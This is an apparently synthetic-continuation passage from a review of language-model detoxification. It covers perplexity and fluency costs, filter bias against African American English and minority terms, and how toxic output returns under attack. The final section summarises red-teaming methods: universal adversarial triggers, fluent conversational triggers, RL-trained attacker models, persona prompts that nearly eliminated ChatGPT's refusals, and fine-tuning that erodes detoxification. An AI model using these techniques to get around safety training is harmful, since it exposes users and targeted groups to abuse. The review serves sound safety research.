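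| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
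| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DAPT raised output perplexity by 23% and left diversity almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on about 1.4 million comments that people had labelled non-toxic did worse than DAPT on toxicity and raised output perplexity by 60%. Part of that rise could be stylistic, since a model trained on online comments will write like a commenter.

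The human ratings suggest that perplexity increases of this size matter less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare DExperts with untreated GPT-2 on 120 prompts, using two pairs of continuations per prompt and three raters per pair. The raters found the two equally fluent, although DExperts' output perplexity was 27% higher. Readers might not notice DAPT's 23% increase either, but Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare DAPT with the untreated model.

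Output perplexities from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model. The Quark paper's figure for untreated GPT-2 Large was less than half of the 25.5 here, so Quark's low score is best compared with the baseline in its own paper, which it exceeds by 11%.

### The 2024 rerun

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Large. Their own method, also called DeStein, adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. The vector points from toxic examples towards non-toxic ones.

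They rescored the prompts with a newer version of the Perspective API, as Pozzobon and colleagues had recommended, and used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. The figures cover both kinds of prompt, except in the last two columns.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Distinct pairs | Output perplexity | Output perplexity, non-toxic prompts | Liu and colleagues' figure, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
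| Untreated | 0.567 | 0.856 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| DAPT | 0.261 | 0.839 | 46.9 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| DExperts | 0.089 | 0.849 | 74.4 | 67.0 | 32.4 |
| DeStein | 0.061 | 0.860 | 37.8 | 34.6 | – |

The untreated model's output perplexity on non-toxic prompts was similar in 2021 and 2024, but the treated models had higher perplexity in 2024. DAPT raised perplexity by 23% in 2021 and 72% in 2024, while DExperts raised it by 27% and 169%. By this measure, DExperts was about as fluent as DAPT in 2021 but much less fluent in 2024.

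The gap appears on non-toxic prompts alone, so the toxic prompts can't be the cause. For DExperts, the gap might come from the order of operations. Liu and colleagues used the main model's probabilities to discard unlikely tokens before applying the two helper models. Discarding tokens after that step would let stranger words through.

DAPT has no such step, but it did remove more toxicity in the rerun. By the equal-rate formula, toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts fell by about 69%, compared with 39% in 2021. Heavier retraining would produce both a bigger drop in toxicity and a greater loss of fluency, although the newer classifier and prompt selection probably account for some of the difference in toxicity. A few broken texts could also have raised the average perplexity. The two papers don't include enough detail to decide between these explanations.

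Diversity varied far less between the two studies, perhaps because so little affects it. When Li and colleagues increased the strength of DeStein's steering sixfold on a set of 100 prompts, output perplexity rose from 27.0 to 66.4, while the score for distinct pairs only moved from 0.857 to 0.859.

### How a whole subject can disappear

Held-out perplexity has a blind spot that Welbl and colleagues described mathematically. They considered a program that filters a model's output. It draws a text x, keeps it with probability c(x), and otherwise draws again. The acceptance probability c(x) depends on a toxicity classifier but never falls below some minimum ε. The filtered system then writes x with probability

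p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where p(x) is the original model's probability and Z is the average acceptance probability. Because c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, p′(x) is at least ε · p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token + (−ln ε)/n

This limit holds however biased the classifier is. With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, it is 1.386/100, or about 0.014, which corresponds to a 1.4% rise in perplexity.

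Suppose 4% of a model's texts are about one subject, each text is 100 tokens long, and the classifier wrongly treats the whole subject as toxic. The filter keeps a quarter of these texts and all texts on other subjects, so the subject's share of the output falls from 4% to about 1%. Perplexity on documents about that subject rises by at most 1.4%. On a test set with the same 4% share, overall perplexity rises by about 0.025%, so GPT-2's perplexity of 18.04 would still be 18.04 to two decimal places.

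A much harsher filter can also raise perplexity very little if the documents are long. One that keeps only one in 100 million texts on the subject practically removes it from the model's output, but raises perplexity on those texts by at most 1.9% if each has 1,000 tokens.

The effect is so small because the filter's penalty applies once per document, and perplexity averages that penalty over every token. The model almost never starts a text on the banned subject, but when given the beginning of one, it can still predict the rest well.

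The proof covers only the filtering of output, but Welbl and colleagues argued that the same concern applies to training on filtered text. If one model matched its training data perfectly and a second learned to imitate the first one's filtered output exactly, the second would have the same bias and the same small rise in loss as that filtered output. Real training is less exact, so this is a reason for caution rather than a measurement. They recommended treating a large rise in loss on some kind of text as evidence of harm, but not treating a small rise as evidence of safety.

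Averaging over a test set also hides damage concentrated in a small part of the text. GPT-2's 2.9% rise in perplexity after DAPT could be spread evenly over all web text, which would hardly matter. The same figure would result if perplexity rose eighteenfold on 1% of the text and stayed the same on the rest. The two averages that Gehman and colleagues report are consistent with either case. Welbl and colleagues broke down their own losses by dialect and topic and found that the increases were uneven.

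### What readers and exams pick up

Welbl and colleagues measured the quality of their models pretrained on filtered text in several ways, so the measures can be compared. One measure was accuracy on Lambada, the last-word prediction test. In another, people read continuations of up to 100 tokens and judged whether each was comprehensible, consistent with its prompt and grammatical.

| Model | Loss on low-toxicity documents | Lambada accuracy | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
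|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 50.1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Highest score allowed 0.2 | 2.33 | 48.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Highest score allowed 0.1 | 2.32 | 43.9% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Highest score allowed 0.05 | 2.47 | 34.9% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 41.9% | – | – | – |

The strictest filter lowered the model's Lambada score by 15 percentage points but barely changed the human ratings. This may be because a model can write a short, grammatical continuation without keeping track of a long passage.

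Loss on clean text also understated the damage. With the limit at 0.1, this loss rose by only 0.02, while Lambada accuracy fell by six points. With the limit at 0.05, the model predicted clean documents better than the unfiltered 417-million-parameter model did, but scored seven points lower on Lambada. Lambada's passages come from novels, and the filter may have removed a lot of similar writing, though Welbl and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

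These models never saw the filtered-out text, so further training an existing model on clean text should do less harm. Accuracy barely changed in all but the largest of Wang and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop in accuracy when they applied DAPT to LLaMA2-13B, training only a small set of added weights. Toxicity probability fell from 0.56 to 0.44. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.7% to 53.0%, which is about 9% of the model's margin over guessing. It fell by 5.1 points in the humanities and 0.6 in science and technology.

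Li and colleagues used GPT-4 and Gemini instead of people to compare DeStein's text with that of rival methods. The models chose DeStein's text in 63% to 79% of comparisons. But they were told to make a single choice based on both low toxicity and how naturally the text followed from the prompt, so the results don't measure fluency separately. The published instructions also list DeStein's text first, so a bias towards the first option would have inflated its score.

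### Which costs are well measured

It is well established how much worse, on average, models predict human text after DAPT on filtered web text. Perplexity rose by 2.9% in Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2. In Wang and colleagues' models, it rose by 1% to 3% in those with up to 8.3 billion parameters and by 17% in the largest. The loss of variety in wording is small and has been well measured for DAPT on GPT-2 Large.

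The loss of fluency is much less certain. Estimates of it for DAPT on GPT-2 Large range from 23% to 72%, and the human ratings of DExperts suggest that readers may not notice a loss at the lower end of that range. The GPT-2 experiments did little to measure general ability, and the later exam results depend heavily on the subject.

Of the possible costs of detoxification, a narrower range of subjects in the model's writing is the least well measured. Held-out perplexity, output perplexity and counts of distinct word sequences can all miss it. A direct test would have the model write many texts without a prompt, before and after fine-tuning, and compare how often each subject comes up. Neither Gehman and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reported such a comparison.

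## The cost for minority dialects and identity groups

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text, and a disproportionate share of it is written in African American English or mentions a minority group. Two 2021 studies, one by Xu and colleagues and the other by Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, found that detoxification made models noticeably worse at handling such text.

African American English is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can say "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually, or "he at home" with no verb. Researchers usually compare it with White-aligned English, the variety associated with White Americans.

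### How harmless text comes to look toxic

The problem begins with the people who label the training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets correlated with surface markers of African American English. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the bias. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also tended to rate the dialect as more toxic. The researchers were surprised to find that the annotators' own race made no difference.

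*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to label African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates.

Classifiers can also misjudge harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim", even if every training label is correct. Abusive comments often target minorities, so these words are unusually common in toxic training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation systems, describes 2018 research showing that classifiers then treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 40% of those containing "gay" are. The odds of toxicity are 1 to 9 overall and 2 to 3 for comments with the word, which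 is six times as high. A classifier that relies heavily on single words will apply much of that increase to a harmless sentence about a gay neighbour's garden.

A filter built on a toxicity classifier removes a larger share of text from some groups than from others. Welbl and colleagues scored tweets with the Perspective API and found that 27.9% of those in African American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English. Removing every tweet above 0.5 would lower the ratio of African American English tweets to White-aligned English tweets by about 15%. The two sets of tweets also differ in content, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

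Word lists can have a larger effect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic dialect classifier to count the African American English documents in C4, the web collection on which DeepMind trained its models. They found 447,032 such documents before C4's developers applied their list of banned words and 280,604 afterwards. The list removed 37% of these documents but only about 8% of the whole collection.

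Some of the removed text was unsuitable. About 15% of the dialect documents in the unfiltered collection overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which can contain a lot of swearing. Three native speakers of the dialect rated samples from both versions and found fewer texts in the filtered version that were inappropriate for a language model or likely to reinforce stereotypes. But they hardly agreed with one another on either question, and they still judged 28.9% of the filtered sample inappropriate.

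African American English was already rare in the training data. Deas and colleagues counted only 2,684 documents in the dialect in OpenWebText, 0.03% of the collection. Gehman and colleagues drew their clean training set from the least toxic 2% of that collection. If their filter had treated the dialect like any other text, the clean set would have contained about 54 of these documents, but the toxicity classifier's bias probably made the number smaller. The dialect classifier also makes mistakes, since native speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 documents it had picked out.

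### What happened to GPT-2

Xu and colleagues detoxified a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 in four ways: DAPT, which fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text; the steering methods PPLM and GeDi; and output filtering, which kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four relied on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled by people, which also supplied the training text for DAPT. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic, because annotators disagreed most about these.

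Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first was in White-aligned English, the second contained tweets with the same meanings in African American English, and the third contained 1,000 tweets with words for minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets about minorities. In terms of loss per token, the second increase is about twice the first. DAPT and GeDi also raised perplexity disproportionately on African American English and on tweets about minority groups. Xu and colleagues did not measure perplexity for output filtering because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

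Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, this ratio rose to nearly 400.

The ratio could grow so large because GeDi multiplies each candidate token's probability by the smaller model's estimate that the text is non-toxic, raised to a power ω. Suppose this estimate is 0.9 for a standard spelling and 0.5 for a dialect spelling. An ω of 0.3 cuts the dialect spelling's probability relative to the standard one by about 16%, while GeDi's default of 30 cuts it by a factor of about 45 million. Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their main perplexity comparison because the default made perplexity nearly infinite. The ratio of nearly 400 therefore reflects strong steering and doesn't show how much damage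 ordinary fine-tuning does. However, Xu and colleagues found that stronger treatment also widened the gap under the other methods.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write 30-token continuations of the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, then asked crowdworkers to choose between a detoxified continuation and one from untreated GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity. The workers rated every method except DAPT as less fluent than untreated GPT-2, and more than 80% of them found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt.

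Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African American English, especially in relevance. In one pair of prompts, the speaker confronts a man and tells him that he or she may be a virgin. The DAPT model continued the standard version sensibly, with "but that he must not be", but gave the dialect version the nonsensical continuation "in a dress because I'm in my 60s". The sample was small, and many crowdworkers may not have known the dialect well enough to judge its style. But each comparison was with untreated GPT-2, so GPT-2's existing weakness in the dialect doesn't fully explain the results.

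Xu and colleagues blamed the biased labels. With DAPT, fine-tuning on any online comments, toxic or not, could also hurt African American English most, because comments differ from tweets and may differ most from tweets in that dialect. Xu and colleagues did not train a copy of GPT-2 on a random sample of comments, toxic ones included, which would have separated the two causes.

They argued that such a model would force speakers of African American English to switch to standard English to be understood. They also worried about models that avoid discussing minorities, citing Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. The harm depends on whether a model has lost the ability to write in a dialect or to understand it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users would still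 want the chatbot to understand them, and higher perplexity on their dialect suggests that detoxification makes it harder for a model to do so.

### Models trained on filtered text from the start

The DeepMind experiment avoids the mismatch between comments and tweets because Welbl and colleagues pretrained every model on versions of the same collection. Their strictest limit on document toxicity, 0.05, more than halved toxicity probability on toxic prompts, but the model predicted text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

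To find out for which groups filtering made the model worse, Welbl and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds, along with tweets in the two dialects. For each group, they measured how much filtering increased the loss compared with the unfiltered model. This separates the effect of filtering from differences between groups that already existed in the unfiltered model.

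The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, at 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering increased the loss most for sentences about Hispanic Americans and least for those about European Americans. Because filtering created these gaps or reversed existing ones, the smaller amount of ordinary web text about these groups can't fully explain them.

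Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on African American English. Filtering raised the loss more on African American English than on White-aligned English. Some of the increase could be a penalty on informal writing in general, because a toxicity limit of 0.05 removes most text that resembles a tweet. Tweets in White-aligned English scored 0.26 on average, and those in African American English scored 0.36.

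The harm may be greater than these losses indicate, because a model can almost stop writing about a group while its loss per token hardly changes.

### False alarms after filtering

Welbl and colleagues also checked the toxicity scores against human judgement. For each model or combination of methods, they prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. They included extra high-scoring continuations and corrected for this in the averages. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt.

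Average human ratings of toxicity fell as the API's scores fell, so detoxification did reduce toxicity. But as filtering became stronger, human ratings matched the API's scores less closely for the highest-scoring text. After strong filtering, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Among continuations in this range that followed toxic prompts, the correlation between human and API scores was 0.65 for the unfiltered model and 0.13 for the most strictly filtered one.

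As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms should make up a larger share of the text a classifier flags. Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations and the classifier flags 300 toxic ones and 100 harmless ones, so a quarter of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification removes 90% of the flagged toxic texts and half of the flagged harmless ones, 30 toxic and 50 harmless texts remain, and over 60% are false alarms. Lowering the toxicity score further would mostly remove harmless text.

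Words for minority groups were disproportionately common among continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the most strictly filtered model, it appeared in 30.2% of those above 0.5. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% for the unfiltered model to 11.7% for the most strictly filtered one. Some false alarms had nothing to do with minorities, such as a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95.

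The share of high-scoring continuations containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%, seemingly because filtering removed most other high-scoring text and left this kind behind. By the equal-rate formula, the filtered model produced at least two thirds fewer high-scoring continuations overall, so the number containing "gay" changed much less than their share, which rose about sevenfold. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

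The human raters agreed only moderately, and their instructions did not cover reclaimed slurs or educational articles about sexual health, both of which matter for text about minorities. The sample also included only three continuations scoring 0.75 or more from the model that combined all three of the team's methods.

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in each dialect as prompts. The API and the human raters gave different answers:

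| Model | API toxicity probability, African American English | API toxicity probability, White-aligned English | Average human score, African American English | Average human score, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Highest score allowed 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to the API, both models wrote more toxic text after prompts in African American English. The human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects. The lack of a gap is especially striking because nobody had told the raters about the dialect or how its speakers use reclaimed words, and annotators without that information tend to overrate the dialect's toxicity. However, with only 100 continuations per model and dialect, and standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04, a real difference of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed.

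These ratings suggest that much of the gap between the dialects in the API's scores came from the classifier. They are consistent with the finding about loss, because a model can generate equally non-toxic text in response to both dialects and still predict one of them less well. Filtering also benefited speakers of African American English, since the human toxicity score after prompts in their dialect fell from 0.11 to 0.02.

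### Would a better classifier solve the problem?

Welbl and colleagues did not consider the trade-off inevitable and suggested that less biased classifiers could ease it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) had already provided some evidence that such classifiers were possible. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, they used adversarial training, which rewards a classifier for detecting toxicity and penalises it for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English, and the classifier still detected hate speech almost as well as before. But Xu and colleagues described the best methods for removing bias as still far from perfect.

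Even a filter with a perfect classifier would remove a larger share of the text about some subjects than about others. If 40% of the comments that mention a group are abusive, the filter will remove that 40%, and the group's share of the training text will shrink. That removes only abuse, as intended, but a filter that works on whole documents would also discard a long article about discrimination because it quotes a few slurs.

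To test the suggestion properly, researchers would train one copy of a model on text filtered with an ordinary classifier and another on the same amount of text filtered with a less biased one, then compare their losses on minority dialects and subjects. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 check whether newer filters are less biased, but they don't train language models on the filtered text.

Filters still tend to remove African American English more often than standard English. Deas and colleagues tried 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts in each dialect, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Most of the 16 favoured transcripts of natural conversation over tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. Classifiers used for scoring show a similar bias. According to *How AI Fails* (2025), toxic-bert,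 a widely used open classifier, rated tweets in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as those in standard English.

The share of mentions of people that would be removed depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured this share for each filter, using web pages that named people with known biographies. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

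| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma collection | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The Perspective API treated the four groups almost equally, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind results, but the choice of threshold could explain the difference. The DeepMind study used thresholds of 0.2 or lower, whereas Welbl and colleagues considered 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. They warned that Jigsaw had aimed its bias corrections at high scores, so the corrections might not help at such low thresholds. A high threshold may therefore be fairer, but it removes far less text and would presumably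 detoxify a model less.

The nearly equal figures are also based on too few removals to rule out a moderate bias. In an average sample, the API removed about 29 mentions of Western women and 6 of post-colonial women. The other filters removed mentions of women more often, partly because they targeted sexual content. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor.

Newer classifiers based on language models have not solved the problem either. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three of them, including Llama Guard, a possible replacement for the Perspective API. They compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups:

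| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The percentages are high because the researchers used sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged. They also did not adjust for content, so if mentions of transgender people occur more often in pornography, some of the gap reflects correct flagging. Still, all three newer systems flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, even though the systems' developers in the United States, China and elsewhere used different definitions of harm.

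Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the older filters flagged and 91.3% of those the newer systems flagged. These shares probably overstate the general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students would have kept, for example, a sentence from a review praising two characters, one of them an African American drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

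## How toxic text came back under prompting and further training

Detoxified models wrote toxic text less often, but a low average rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone tries to provoke it. If one prompt in 10,000 always led to an insult and the others never did, the average rate would be 0.01%, and a test on a few thousand random prompts would probably miss the problem. But anyone who found such a prompt could produce insults at will. Researchers have tried increasingly strong ways to elicit toxic text, from ordinary sentence openings to automatic searches for prompts that trigger it and further training of the weights.

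### Prompts taken from ordinary text

Gehman and colleagues ran the mildest test, prompting GPT-2 with the first halves of sentences from the web. Even after fine-tuning on non-toxic text, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 59% of toxic prompts and 23% of non-toxic ones, though any single continuation was usually non-toxic.

On 327 prompts, every model in the study, including the detoxified versions of GPT-2, wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. The five untreated models all wrote such text on 1,225 prompts, and at least one detoxified model avoided it on about three quarters of those. The count of 327 probably excludes the steering method PPLM, because Gehman and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of the prompts, and a random tenth would contain only about 120 of the 1,225. Each of the other models wrote such text on at least 327 prompts,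 and probably on more, because a prompt was left out of the count if even one model avoided it.

Some of these prompts were already toxic, but others looked harmless and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". A quotation mark signals that someone else's words follow, and writers often quote people because they said something outrageous. "Full of" has only a few common endings, and some of them are rude. At least 10% of the 1,225 prompts came from unreliable news sites or from banned or quarantined Reddit communities.

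Training a model on its own filtered output also left it weak on toxic prompts. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CMD*, applied this method to GPT-2 XL and compared it with steering:

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, untreated | 80.5% | 25.6% |
| Training on its own filtered text | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| DExperts | 56.1% | 12.6% |
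| GeDi | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Training removed a third of the failures on non-toxic prompts but only about a sixth on toxic ones. These figures need some caution because the paper's results for GeDi on toxic prompts are inconsistent. It reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.64, but also that only 3.5% of the prompts led to a score of 0.5 or more. Even if all of those scored 1 and the rest scored just under 0.5, the average would be only about 0.52.

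### Prompts found by search

An attacker can search for a prompt that produces toxic text instead of relying on sentences from the web. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used an automatic search to find a short sequence of tokens that made the smallest GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user typed next. They read 100 samples and judged 63% explicitly racist and 98% racial or offensive. One word from the sequence, used alone, led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. The full sequence also led to explicit racism in 58% of samples from a GPT-2 three times as large, which the search had never used, so an attacker could find such a sequence on one model and use it on another.

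The sequence was gibberish, so a program could easily detect and block it. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) looked for triggers that would pass as conversation. The researchers ran 100 conversations with a small version of DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2. Half were on neutral topics from Wikipedia and half on more sensitive ones from Reddit, and the attacker sent one trigger in each. Measured with GPT-2, the nonsense triggers had an average perplexity of about 10 million and the new ones about 160, compared with 39 for normal conversation.

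Human judges rated about 20% of the chatbot's replies to these messages as toxic. The researchers also tried to provoke the chatbot by hand and succeeded about 10% of the time. Attacks worked regardless of topic, but the most toxic messages worked best and the least toxic worked worst. The messages were therefore inconspicuous more because they were fluent than because they were polite.

Mehrabi and colleagues also built a defence that needs no retraining. It hides the words that provoked a toxic reply and has the model generate the reply again. In tests with ordinary GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, the number of toxic outputs fell by 81% as measured by the defence's own classifier, but by only 31% as measured by the Perspective API and 23% by a third classifier. The defence evidently fitted its own classifier better than the others, the same problem that arises when a toxicity score is used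 as both the reward and the test.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions to provoke another, a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. They first had the attacking model write half a million questions without asking for anything provocative, and only 2.3% of a sample were offensive. The chatbot still replied offensively to 18,444 of the half million questions, or 3.7%. They scored the replies with their own classifier because the Perspective API, which didn't take the rest of the conversation into account, had done poorly.

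After Perez and colleagues trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward, over 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, so the result mostly reflects one weak spot in the chatbot. A gentler version of the training produced more varied questions, about as effective and diverse as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. The 3.7% rate for the same chatbot is closer to the risk from ordinary questions. The higher rate shows how badly the chatbot could do once an attacker had learned what worked.

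Wallace et al. and Mehrabi et al. attacked models that nobody had detoxified. The Gopher chatbot had no further training against toxicity, only a written description of good behaviour at the start of each conversation. These results show how toxic a model can become under attack without detoxification training, but not how much that training would have helped.

In two experiments described earlier, researchers did search for prompts that would draw toxic text from models trained to avoid it. He and Glass found such prompts much less often after training against abusive replies, and the worst prompt that Korbak and colleagues found had far less effect on a model pretrained with toxicity labels than on an ordinary one. But He and Glass tested with insults much like the training examples, and Korbak and colleagues used labels from the start of pretraining, so neither result necessarily holds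 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on clean text.

### Personas and newer chat models

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and to decline some requests. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training still worked when they told the model to speak as a particular person. They used the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to developers in March 2023 and gave it 90 personas, including historical figures, common names and general types such as "a bad person".

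In one test, the model continued 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once per persona. In another, the researchers asked it to say something bad about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. For the second test, they recorded the highest toxicity score in five attempts. They also measured how often the model answered a request for toxic remarks instead of declining.

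| Persona | Average toxicity, continued prompts | Average toxicity, remarks about subjects | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.09 | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.11 | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.42 | 0.62 | 96% |
| A nasty person | 0.53 | 0.63 | 92% |
| A terrible person | 0.49 | 0.64 | 94% |

Without a persona, ChatGPT looked safe on both tests. A one-line change to its instructions raised toxicity about sixfold and nearly eliminated refusals. Asking the model to be "a nasty person" is close to asking for nasty remarks, so this mainly shows that it followed instructions. InstructGPT had behaved similarly when asked to be offensive.

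The personas based on historical figures are more informative, because the instruction named a person without mentioning bad behaviour. In remarks about subjects, average toxicity was 0.40 for dictators, 0.29 for journalists, 0.24 for sportspeople and 0.15 for businesspeople. When the model only continued prompts, these groups scored between 0.11 and 0.16, not far above the 0.09 with no persona. Naming a person seems to have made little difference by itself, but it made the model much more likely to be abusive on request. A company could also choose a persona for its chatbot without expecting this effect, and its users would not see the instruction.

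That version of ChatGPT is out of date, but several 2026 tests found plenty of toxic output from newer open models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found toxicity probabilities above 98% on toxic prompts for models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1. Gemma 7B reached 98.4%, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. These probabilities are higher than GPT-2's 88%, but the prompts were different, so they don't show that newer models are worse. Non-toxic prompts mostly led to non-toxic output, and models with explicit fine-tuning were less toxic.

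*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested models already trained to follow instructions. It used prompts from ToxiGen, the set of statements about social groups, as a deliberate stress test. The share of toxic responses was 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 38.3% for Llama 3 8B, 37.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 33.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. These are percentages of all responses, not of prompts that produced at least one toxic response.

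All of these models are small by current standards. There are fewer results for the largest commercial models, partly because developers now emphasise other tests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed developers' reports on recent models. It found that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, included safety tests but no separate evaluation of toxicity.

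### Further training on harmless text

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train them further, usually for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how this affects models that developers have already made less toxic. They separately fine-tuned six small chat models on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They made one pass through the data on a single modest graphics processor and trained only a small set of added weights.

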